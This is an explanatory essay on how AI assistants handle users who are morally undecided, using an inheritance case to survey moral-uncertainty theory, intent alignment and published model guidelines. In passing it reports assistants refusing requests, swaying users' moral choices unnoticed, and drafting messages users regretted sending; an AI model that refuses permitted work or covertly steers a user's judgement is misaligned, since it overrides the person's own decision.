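# How an AI assistant should act when its user is morally uncertain or confused

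## What it means to act for someone who has not decided what is right

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks given in ordinary language. Many of these tasks have a moral side, such as writing a message that ends a relationship, planning an elderly parent's care, or replying to someone who is asking for money. Sometimes the user has not decided what is right. How the assistant should act then is a question for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Philosophers' work on moral uncertainty and autonomy is also relevant to this question.

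Suppose a woman is the sole heir under her aunt's will. The aunt's carer says the aunt promised her £20,000. The promise is not legally binding. The heir writes to an assistant: "Draft a letter telling her she gets nothing. I keep going back and forth on whether that is right."

Any current assistant can write the letter in seconds. The usual reason to do so is that the user has made up her mind, but the heir's second sentence indicates that she has not. An assistant could ignore that sentence, and sometimes it would be right to. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of how language models and people handle dilemmas about allocating organs, argues for taking hesitation seriously because it can be a sign of an unresolved moral conflict or a need to think for longer. How an assistant can help depends on why the user is hesitating.

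### Kinds of uncertainty and confusion

The heir's message could come from several different states of mind. A slightly different message would have given each of them away.

| The heir's state | What she might have written |
|---|---|
| Uncertain about the facts | "I don't know whether my aunt ever promised her the money." |
| Morally uncertain | "My aunt did promise. I can't tell whether her promise binds me." |
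| Morally confused: contradictory views | "Every promise has to be kept, but nobody has to keep one that isn't in writing." |
| Morally confused: a mistaken premise | "The law lets me keep the money, so refusing can't be wrong." |
| Morally confused: an unformed view | "I've never thought about what I owe to people my aunt made promises to." |
| Decided, but ambiguous in wording | "Tell her she gets nothing under the will." |

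Evidence can settle a doubt about the facts. If someone is unsure whether a promise was made, a neighbour may have heard it, or an aunt may have mentioned it in a letter. Moral uncertainty is the doubt about what is right that remains once the facts are known. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows exactly what the money would do, but she does not know whether she has to give it away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

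The heir is in Alice's position if she is sure about the promise but unsure what follows from it. She might have a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.6 that a promise lapses when the person who made it dies, and 0.4 that whoever inherits the estate also takes on the promise. Using these credences to choose an act also requires a measure of how strongly each view favours each act, called choiceworthiness.

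Lay people seem to distinguish factual from moral doubt too. In a dissertation at Heidelberg, Theisen found that their thinking about moral uncertainty has two psychological dimensions, which closely track this distinction. Theisen also found that they do not accept moral ignorance as an excuse. If refusing is wrong, the heir should not count on anyone forgiving her because she was unsure.

Moral confusion involves an error that needs correcting, whereas credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are coherent. An heir who thinks that every promise binds and that unwritten promises do not has to give up or qualify one of those beliefs, because weighing them against each other would leave the contradiction in place. The heir who reasons from the law makes a different error. Her legal right to keep the money doesn't settle whether she ought to keep it, and an assistant can point that out without taking a side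 on the carer's claim.

An unformed view is harder to spot because it looks just like uncertainty. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes the two using the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Even if the student knew exactly what he would achieve in the war and how his mother would fare without him, he might still prefer neither course.

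The heir may have no preference between paying and refusing without seeing them as equally good. Suppose she then learns that refusing would leave her £50 better off than she had thought. If the options had been exactly equal to her, the £50 should make her prefer refusing. If it does not, they were never equal, and Wang calls such options incommensurable. Wang thinks people can come to prefer one option by deliberating, without learning any new fact. A minority of philosophers reply that hard choices are hard only because people do not know which option is better. If Wang is right, an assistant that tries to find out what the heir "really" thinks may be looking for a view she has not yet formed.

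These distinctions are open to dispute. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor proposes replacing the broad idea of moral uncertainty with three narrower ones: deferring to what one would conclude after reflection, having under-defined values (on purpose or by accident), and being unsure about metaethics, such as whether any moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. An heir who cannot tell whether the promise binds her could be in any of these positions.

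Wording can be ambiguous even when the user has no moral doubt. The will does leave the carer nothing, so a letter telling her that "she gets nothing under the will" might simply report its contents, or it might mean that the heir refuses to pay her from any source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, advises that when the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, stating its assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. The same passage covers inconsistent instructions, but the advice fits them less well because an undecided heir may not have an intention to guess at.

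A person can also have a clear preference and fail to state it. In an example from *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), a traveller asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and the agent picks one with an extremely long layover. She already disliked long layovers but had not said so, and better instructions or a look at her earlier bookings would have solved the problem. The study found that people's past choices guided an AI agent better than their written instructions did, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words.

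Real messages rarely fall into just one of these categories. The heir may doubt that her aunt made the promise, wonder whether it would bind her anyway, and half believe that the law settles the matter, all in one evening, but the assistant has only two sentences to go on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can rely only on what it observes in the current interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation or intent.

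### Principals and what they want

A principal is the person on whose behalf someone else acts, as a client is to a lawyer. Here the principal is the user. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the character and conduct that the company wants from Claude, distinguishes principals, whose instructions count, from third parties, whose interests count although Claude does not act for them. (Anthropic includes itself and the businesses that build on Claude among the principals, but neither has a part in this case.)

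The heir is a principal and the carer is not, although the carer has £20,000 at stake. When Claude negotiates for someone, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. By that standard, the letter should tell the carer nothing false, but the assistant is not her advocate. The assistant can still include the carer's side of the story, because the heir asked whether refusing is right, and the answer depends largely on what she owes the carer.

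Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2018 that an AI is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Researchers now call this intent alignment, and it gives one answer to what acting well for the heir would mean. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the store to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. The AI still counts as aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted.

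The AI counts as aligned because Christiano means "what the operator wants" de dicto: the AI is trying to satisfy that description, whatever turns out to fit it. Read de re, the phrase would refer to the oranges the operator actually wants, and the AI would fail. An aligned AI would also try to do what the operator wants when deciding whether to ask questions. Before asking about apples and oranges, it would consider how much the choice matters to the operator, how confident it already is, and how annoying the question would be.

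In that story, the operator has a favourite fruit and the AI is mistaken about which one. The heir may have no comparable preference for an AI to be mistaken about. Christiano granted that "what the operator wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and people in the field dispute how much the definition leaves open.

In the heir's case, the phrase could refer to at least three things. She wants the letter, since she asked for it. She also wants the right outcome, or she would not be going back and forth. And presumably she wants a decision she can still stand by in a year. A letter that flatly refuses gives her what she asked for, but the wrong outcome if the promise does bind her. Whether she can stand by the decision depends partly on how she reaches it, since she could come to resent even a generous cheque if an assistant talked her into writing it.

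The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the general problem in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). An AI might align with a person's instructions, with their intentions, with the preferences that their behaviour reveals, with the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, or with their interests. For the heir these come apart:

- Her instruction is the letter, while her intention is unsettled by her own account.
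- Revealed preferences are informative only about choices that people meet in real life, as Gabriel notes, and she has probably never before inherited an estate with a promise attached.
- Informed preferences look more promising. But Gabriel, following Hume, points out that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any goal whatever, which would include keeping every penny.
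- Her financial interest is plain enough, and she did not ask about it.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) builds on Gabriel's list and adds that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (scaled down to suit poor circumstances). The heir's preference is at least underspecified.

It may also take shape during the conversation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in psychology and behavioural economics which suggests that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. People express different preferences depending on whether they are asked to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They view a medical treatment more favourably when told the chance of survival than when told the equivalent chance of death. After a choice, people also tend to value the chosen option more and the rejected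 one less, most often when their original preference was weak or uncertain. The heir's preference is like this, so once she has sent a refusal she may well grow surer that refusing was right. The same could happen if she instead sent an offer of half the money.

### The options

An assistant can write the refusal as requested and leave the heir to resolve her doubt. It can hedge, in the sense of choosing an act by weighing several moral theories at once, and perhaps draft a letter that offers the carer part of the sum. 80,000 Hours' *Moral uncertainty*, an introduction from a careers-advice organisation, recommends this approach to people who are deciding for themselves. The assistant can ask a clarifying question about the facts, the instruction or the heir's values before it drafts anything. Or it can lay out the considerations for and against paying, with or without a recommendation, and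 leave the decision to her. Some of these options combine easily; for example, an assistant could write the letter and put a question underneath it.

Declining to help or delaying also has effects. Anthropic tells Claude that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe. In this case, the heir holds the money, so while nobody writes anything, the carer goes without it and does not know whether she will receive it, and she may be making plans that depend on it. If the assistant declines, the heir can write the refusal herself in five minutes, perhaps in harsher words. The heir may also take the assistant's reluctance as a judgment of her.

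Each option should be assessed for its effect on the heir's autonomy and for how much hidden influence it carries. Autonomy here means governing her own choices by reasons and values that she accepts as her own. Hidden influence means changes to her moral view or her choice that the assistant causes and that she does not notice or cannot trace. She can give up the choice without any hidden influence, for example by knowingly letting the assistant decide and copying out its letter word for word. Hidden influence can also be present when she writes every word herself, if the conversation beforehand swayed her without her noticing.

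In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from a week in December 2025. They used language models to flag conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or value-laden actions over to the assistant. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe potential for at least one of these, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

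The researchers observed actual harm much less often. Some users sent their partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 5,500. The researchers detected no case in which a user had made a moral judgement untrue to their own values. But their method could detect harm only when users recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, so it would miss any influence that users did not notice.

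## Carrying out the request as given

The simplest thing an assistant can do is write the letter the heir asked for. It drafts a refusal to the carer and doesn't comment on the heir's remark that she keeps going back and forth. A client who tells a secretary "I feel awful about this, but please type it up" expects a typed letter and might resent a conversation about the feeling.

### Reasons to do what she asked

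The money is legally hers, and so is the decision about it. Unlike the assistant, she knew her aunt and knows the carer. Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide things "within their own life and purview", and to treat users as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. This decision may not fall wholly within the heir's purview, since it concerns what she owes to somebody else. But people often settle such matters for themselves, for example when they stop lending money to a brother, and few people would think their bank should have a say.

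The heir also remains responsible for the decision. She will read the draft, sign it and post it, and if refusing is wrong, she will have done wrong. An assistant that softened the letter or held it back would be taking part in the decision without having to live with it, while the heir may run into the carer in the village shop for the next ten years.

Another reason is predictability, which OpenAI uses to justify its defaults, the behaviours a model falls back on when nobody has specified a preference. People can anticipate what the model will do without writing detailed instructions each time. If an assistant sometimes wrote the letter and sometimes answered with a discussion of promises, users would find it hard to rely on. They would probably also learn to keep their doubts to themselves. The heir could avoid the discussion by deleting her second sentence, and the assistant would then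 have less information about her.

Anthropic agrees that clear rules make a model more predictable than judgement does and harder to manipulate, and that violations of rules are easier to spot. It still generally prefers to cultivate judgement, because rules often don't cover a situation that comes up and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly.

The remaining reason, which OpenAI set out in March 2026, concerns who decides what is right for a very large number of people. OpenAI's goal is to benefit humanity, but it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a "chain of command", an order of authority that determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. It wants them to do this even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

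The alternative would be to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. OpenAI would have to train that view into the model, so the company would end up "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If a solicitor declines on principle to write to the carer, the heir can find another solicitor, but a model that declines will also refuse everyone else who brings it a similar request.

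OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. It wants the model to write the plan, and considers it a violation to dwell on the need to justify the business ethically.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant's moral behavior already depends on which company made it. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes Philosophy Bench, a test by Benedict Brady that ran models from four companies through 100 scenarios, including one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of the requests that would have violated a duty-based moral principle. xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out requests that other models refused, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models relied heavily on the user's preferences.

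Three language models scored the answers by majority vote, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then, so the spread is more informative than any single figure. Assistants from different companies applied different moral policies to the same request. Unlike the heir, though, the sales executive has already made up his mind.

Following instructions is not morally neutral either. OpenAI decided that its models may help with a tobacco business but not with a bomb, and it acknowledges that defining "helpful and safe" involves value judgements. It defends these judgements on the grounds that it makes them in public, where people can read them and object.

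The scope of OpenAI's argument matters more in the heir's case. The argument is about which instructions a model should obey, and a model could obey all of hers and still mention the doubt she expressed when giving them. That would not impose the company's morality on her, because she raised the doubt herself.

### What she asked for and what she meant

Even an assistant that only wants to do as it is told has to interpret the instruction. Anthropic lists five things for Claude to pay attention to when someone gives it a task, and most of its examples come from programming. They carry over to the heir fairly well:

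- **Immediate desires** are the specific outcomes the person wants from this interaction, which Claude should interpret "neither too literally nor too liberally". A letter consisting of the words "You get nothing" would be too literal. A letter offering £10,000 would be too liberal.
- **Final goals** are the motives behind the request. A user who asks for help with one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, though it need not fix them. The heir presumably wants her dealings with the carer to end in a way she can live with.
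- **Background desiderata** are standards that the person might not mention even if asked about their goals. The heir would probably expect a letter to someone who nursed her aunt to be civil. She would also expect it not to deny a promise that she believes her aunt made.
- **Autonomy** covers the user's right to decide. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.
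- **Wellbeing** means the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. If a user mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to address it.

The example of the extra bugs is the most useful here. The assistant notices the heir's doubt while doing another job, so by analogy it should point out the doubt without trying to resolve it.

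The rule about voicing concerns fits the heir less well. Anthropic wrote it for cases in which Claude disagrees with the user. Claude objects, the user insists, and Claude goes ahead, which works because the user's wishes are clear. The heir has conflicting wishes, so the principle of respecting her wishes doesn't determine which one Claude should follow. Claude may also have no concern of its own to voice.

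Anthropic tells Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and otherwise to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. This rule doesn't settle the heir's case either, because her instruction is clear and her doubt is about whether following it would be right.

An appeal to her wellbeing would not help much either. *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers*, a piece in a newsletter on the philosophy of computing, criticises Anthropic for leaving the concept unspecified and warns that Claude could use it to justify all sorts of behaviour. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, in getting what they want, or in having certain goods whether or not they want them. The heir might feel happier with the £20,000 or happier without the guilt, and her desires conflict. If loyalty to a dead relative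 is one of the goods that make a life go well, she would be better off paying even if she never agreed. An assistant could defend either letter by choosing a theory of wellbeing that supports it.

### The rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

Three large developers have published rules relevant to the heir's request. Anthropic released its constitution for Claude in January 2026. The 79-page document replaced a much shorter set of principles from 2023, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*.

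OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which the company reorganised it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that the company's models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions and values. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) says that faithfulness does not mean obeying to the letter.

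Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is a first draft from September 2026, and Microsoft has not trained its current models on it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the company released the draft for six weeks of public consultation and expects a revised version to guide development from 2027. Microsoft is also preparing tests of 15 basic behaviours, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

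| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | January 2026 | 29 October 2026 | First draft, September 2026 |
| Moral questions | Being ethical generally takes priority over being helpful | The model follows instructions within fixed limits | The model weighs the risk of enabling harm against the risk of refusing needlessly |
| Unclear requests | Find the most plausible reading; ask if the request is genuinely ambiguous | Use judgement where understanding is incomplete | Stay within the authorised task |
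| Taking a position | Speak frankly, as a knowledgeable friend would, with an opinion where relevant | Stay objective unless someone explicitly asks for a perspective | Decline to make a high-stakes personal decision for the user |
| Steering users | Avoid flattery and manipulation, and also moralising | Strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Avoid flattery; discourage excessive dependence |
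| Source | Anthropic | OpenAI, Infobae, Newsroom America | Help Net Security, InfoCom |

All three companies would probably let the assistant write the letter. Under Microsoft's draft, for example, the response should be proportionate to the likely harm, and Help Net Security lists context, scale, reversibility and directness among the factors. By most of these factors, a lawful letter to one person is low in potential harm, and the heir can still send a cheque later if she changes her mind.

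One of OpenAI's examples concerns someone comparing job offers. Infobae reports that the model may take into account a priority the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it. By the same reasoning, if the heir had told the assistant a month ago that she always keeps her word, it could openly bring that up now. Making the letter warmer because of it, without telling her, would not meet the condition.

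Infobae also reports that the model should not infer that a user wants a particular slant merely from what it believes the user would like to hear. If the heir seems to be hoping for permission to refuse, the assistant should not supply it unasked. This could easily happen inside the letter itself, if the draft explained to the carer that informal promises lapse at death. The heir never made that argument, and she might adopt it because it reads well. (Researchers have studied flattery by assistants experimentally, and their results belong with the evidence on hidden influence.)

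In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced a clarification of how models should handle false or unsupported premises. It is unclear whether this covers a bad inference from a true premise, as when a confused heir reasons from her legal right to the money.

Microsoft's planned tests come closest to the heir's situation. According to InfoCom, one scenario checks whether a model declines to make or carry out a high-stakes personal decision for a user. Drafting the letter probably doesn't count as carrying out the decision, but sending it from her email account probably does. It is also unclear whether the stakes are high, since they may be modest for the heir if the estate is large, but £20,000 could be a year's income for the carer.

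None of these provisions settles what to do for someone who is undecided. They cover how to find out what a user wants, how to avoid distorting it and when to defer to it, and each depends on the user having something definite in mind. If the assistant asks the heir whether she really wants to refuse and she says she still doesn't know, it can't work out what to do next from a rule to ask or a rule to respect her wishes.

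Some of the gaps are well known. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, finds the October Model Spec philosophically similar to its predecessor. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of the added examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The job offers example is arguably one of these, since nobody would object to a model remembering that a person likes predictable hours. In a related complaint, the philosophy newsletter expresses surprise that Anthropic's constitution does not contain more guidance on how Claude should conduct a moral inquiry.

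Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company wants advice on how a model should deal with someone in a sensitive state, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*. The company also asked the public how to make "human flourishing" more concrete, ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports. It accepts that models may behave differently in ambiguous or novel situations, according to NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms*. OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Model Spec, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports. These companies' models may therefore not respond to the heir as the rules recommend.

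### Objections

A request is normally good evidence of what a person wants. The heir's request is weaker evidence than most because she questioned it in her next sentence. If the reason for following instructions is that they express what the user wants, that reason is weaker when the user says she is torn.

Defenders of instruction-following can reply that the user's request, even if it is weak evidence, may still be the best evidence available. An assistant that sets her request aside must act on either a guess about a stranger or a moral view from its training. Asking for a draft also commits her to very little. People sometimes write a letter to find out whether they can bear to send it, and seeing the refusal on the page might resolve her doubt faster than a discussion would.

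The reply depends on the heir having a draft to read. If she asked an AI agent with access to her email to tell the carer she gets nothing, the agent could send the message itself, and the heir would lose a chance to hesitate. Anthropic considers a user's reliance on Claude acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. The heir would probably endorse having had help with the wording, but she might not endorse the message going out so quickly that she didn't reconsider her decision.

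If the assistant simply does as it is asked, whether the carer gets the £20,000 may also depend on when the heir makes her request. Suppose she asks for a letter of refusal at nine o'clock and the assistant writes it. If she had asked at ten, after finding a birthday card from the carer among her aunt's papers, she might have wanted a letter promising the money, and the assistant would have written that just as readily.

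The same is true of letters written by hand, and she can come back at ten and ask for the other one. An assistant that writes whatever she asks for makes it easy for her to change her mind, at least until she posts something. But a difficult letter used to take an evening to write, which gave her time to reconsider, and an assistant removes that delay. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that some users sent messages Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. If the heir sends the refusal, she can still pay later, but the carer will have read it.

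In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI asks models to avoid irreversible actions where possible, keep their actions proportionate to the objective and reduce bad surprises, while balancing these aims against finishing the task quickly and well. By those criteria, an assistant can draft either letter at any hour but should be much slower to send one.

The result is harder to justify to the carer. She loses out because of the refusal, and she has no say because she is not a principal. The arguments from autonomy and responsibility both concern the heir, and neither gives the carer a reason to accept the result.

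One reply is that an assistant cannot serve two people with opposed interests, and that the carer is free to get her own help. Another is that the companies already give third parties some protection. Anthropic requires honesty and consideration towards them, and OpenAI's value of care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, Newsroom America reports. The law also protects the other side in most disputes, so helping one party does not leave the other defenceless.

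The law does not help the carer here, because the promise is not legally binding. Her claim is purely moral, and it has force only if the heir takes it seriously. The heir's doubt is all that keeps her from refusing outright. An assistant that doesn't mention the doubt does not wrong the carer in any way covered by Anthropic's rules on honesty, but it does make it easier for the heir to stop thinking about her. This is an objection to sending back the letter alone, and it is much weaker if the assistant also mentions the doubt.

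### The letter alone, and the letter with a reminder

Suppose the assistant sends back only this:

> Thank you for the care you gave my aunt. I understand that she spoke of leaving you £20,000. Her will makes no provision for this, and I have decided not to make a payment.

The letter is polite, does not deny the promise, and leaves the heir free to change her mind later. But "I have decided" will be true only if she signs. The assistant wrote it because refusal letters usually contain a line like it, and a tired person could take it to describe a decision she has already made.

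In the other version, the assistant adds one sentence for her below the letter: "You mentioned that you keep going back and forth on whether refusing is right." She can still send the letter at once. The reminder contains no moral view except her own, so OpenAI's worry about adjudicating morality does not apply. The tobacco example is not an objection to it either, because that user had expressed no doubts and the model would have introduced them.

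The reminder needs careful wording. "Are you sure this is fair to her?" suggests that the assistant thinks it is unfair, while "It's natural to have second thoughts" suggests that the doubt is only nerves. Even a plain reminder pushes the user slightly towards waiting, since it draws attention to a reason to wait. Silence pushes her towards sending, and that influence is harder for her to notice and dismiss.

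Sometimes it is better for the assistant to write the letter without comment. She may have said that she has talked it over with her sister and only wants help with the wording, or the assistant may have already reminded her and be on the third revision. Repeating the point would then be nagging, and Anthropic's rule of voicing a concern and then respecting the user's wishes seems right.

If the heir forgot about her doubt while getting the letter written, a one-sentence reminder may be enough. It helps a confused heir less, because it doesn't correct her mistake about law and morality. And if she has been going back and forth for three weeks, she already knows she is undecided, so the reminder brings her no closer to knowing whether to send the letter.

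## Hedging across moral theories on the user's behalf

The heir may never find out whether her aunt's promise binds her, but the carer needs an answer anyway. Philosophers have worked out several procedures for people in this position. Each uses a person's credences in rival moral views to select an act, without requiring the person to settle which view is true. They designed most of these for people deciding for themselves, but an assistant could run one on the heir's behalf and write whichever letter it selects.

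Suppose, as before, that the heir has 0.6 credence that the promise lapsed when her aunt died (the will-only view) and 0.4 credence that it passed to her with the estate (the promise view).

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest procedure is to act on whichever view seems most likely to be true. Edward Gracely proposed it in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues, who reject it, call it "my favourite theory". The heir finds the will-only view most likely, so she would refuse.

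The rule would suit an assistant in some ways, because it needs no numbers beyond the credences, and the heir would be acting on a view that she mostly believes and could explain to the carer. But the result depends on how the views are divided. Her 0.6 might consist of 0.35 for the view that every promise lapses at death and 0.25 for the view that heirs take on only written promises. The promise view would then have the highest credence, at 0.4, and under the rule she should pay in full, although her beliefs haven't changed.

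Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a version of the rule in 2014, answer that two theories count as one if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people are rarely certain of that, so anyone's favourite theory would have a tiny credence. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism (the view that one should bring about the greatest total wellbeing) and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give extra weight to the worse off. Under the rule, she would have to do what utilitarianism requires even when all the other theories implied that it was wrong.

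The heir could avoid this difficulty by choosing the act most likely to be permissible, which is still refusing to pay, however finely anyone divides her views. But this rule also ignores how much is at stake. She may think that refusing would be a betrayal if the promise binds her, and that paying would merely be too generous if it does not.

### Weighing probability against stakes

Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes both probability and stakes into account. Ted Lockhart, Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli defended approaches of this kind between 2000 and 2009, and MacAskill and colleagues adopt it as their default. For each act, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, then adds up the results:

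*Expected choiceworthiness of an act = the sum, over all theories, of (credence in the theory × choiceworthiness of the act on that theory)*

The numbers below are invented, but they fit the heir's situation reasonably well.

| | Refuse | Pay half (£10,000) | Pay in full (£20,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will-only view (credence 0.6) | 10 | 6 | −5 |
| Promise view (credence 0.4) | −40 | 5 | 20 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −10 | 5.6 | 5 |

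On the will-only view, paying half is a kind gift to someone who looked after her aunt, while paying in full means treating a remark as a debt and leaves less for the heir's own family. On the promise view, refusing is a serious wrong, and paying half makes up for much of it. Refusing scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−40) = −10, paying in full scores 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 20 = 5, and paying half scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.6. So the heir should pay half, although it is not the best act on either view.

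That may seem perverse, since she would be choosing an option she knows is second best. MacAskill and colleagues defend such choices with the case of Susan, a doctor who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare matters as much as a human's and that it doesn't matter at all. The whole vial would raise Anne's welfare to 50 or Charlotte's to 100, and splitting it would bring each of them to 49.

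Splitting the drug is worse than the best option by 1 if Charlotte's welfare counts for nothing, and by 2 if it counts fully. Giving the whole vial to either patient risks a loss of 50. MacAskill and colleagues think Susan would be reckless not to split the drug. They argue that a conscientious person does not choose what she believes is wrong over what she believes is right, but that Susan does not know which option is right.

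They also argue that people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat other kinds. If a bet pays a dollar when the thousandth digit of pi is a 7, someone who doesn't know the digit should pay up to ten cents for it, even though the digit could not have been different and moral truths are supposed to be necessary in the same way. People cannot always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. The heir may doubt that there was a promise because she isn't sure what her aunt said, or because she isn't sure what turns a kind remark into a promise. It would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding how cautious to be.

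### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, described a different procedure that he was developing with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. A small group of delegates can still win on the issues that matter most to their theory by giving up influence on others.

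In a parliament of 100, the heir's will-only view has 60 delegates and her promise view has 40, so a straight vote would favor refusing. To prevent a bare majority from always winning, Bostrom has the delegates believe that each act's chance of being chosen equals its share of the vote, although the parliament in fact always takes the act with the most votes.

With that belief, both sides have a reason to compromise. Without a bargain, the will-only delegates expect a 60% chance of refusal and a 40% chance of full payment, which is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4 on their own scale. Half payment for certain is worth 6 to them. The promise delegates expect 0.6 × (−40) + 0.4 × 20 = −16 on theirs, and half payment is worth 5 to them. All 100 delegates should therefore vote for half payment. If it is the only compromise on offer, both sides should accept it for any credence in the promise view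 between about 0.27 and 0.75.

Bostrom called the model a metaphor and "a bit under-determined", but thought it gets things roughly right. Other compromises, such as a quarter of the money, would reopen the bargaining. The delegates are also supposed to trade votes across many decisions, whereas an assistant asked for one letter sees only one decision.

### How easily the answer changes

The margin between 5.6 and 5 is narrow. If the heir's credence in the promise view rises from 0.4 to 0.43, paying in full scores 5.75 and paying half 5.57, so she should hand over the whole £20,000. Few people could say whether their credence in a moral view was 0.40 or 0.43.

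Doubling the promise view's numbers has the same effect. Paying in full then scores 13, paying half 7.6 and refusing −26. Any increase of more than a tenth is enough. This matters because it is unclear what would make a 20 on one view worth twice a 10 on another. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who could push one person in front of a train to save five. On utilitarianism she must push, and on a Kantian view, which forbids using people merely as a means, she must not. It is hard to know how to begin working out whether letting five die is as bad on the first theory as killing one is on the second.

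MacAskill and colleagues think that such comparisons are often meaningful, and they propose other methods for when they are not. If the theories have numerical scores but no common unit, variance voting rescales them so that each theory's scores have the same variance. For the heir, paying half then comes first with 0.38, against 0.05 for refusing and −0.43 for paying in full. For theories that only rank the acts, MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count, in which an act earns a point from each theory for every act ranked below it, weighted by credence in that theory. Refusing then comes first with 1.2 points, against 1 for paying half and 0.8 for paying in full.

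| Method | Original numbers | Credence in promise view raised to 0.43 | Promise view's numbers doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Pay half | Pay in full | Pay in full |
| Moral parliament | Pay half | Pay half | Pay half |
| Variance voting | Pay half | Pay half | Pay half |
| Borda count | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The carer could therefore get nothing, £10,000 or £20,000, depending on a technical choice that the heir has probably never heard of. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the content of the theories, including what each implies about the nature of morality, should determine how to compare and combine them. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but the assistant would need to know much more about the heir's two views than she has told it, and perhaps more than she knows herself.

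Another problem is fanaticism, in which a view the user thinks is very unlikely determines the decision because its stakes are enormous. Suppose the heir moves 0.01 of her credence from the will-only view to a third view, on which paying in full scores 0 and paying any less scores −1,000. The expected score of paying half falls to −4.46, while that of paying in full is 5.05, so she should pay everything because of a view she considers 99% likely to be false.

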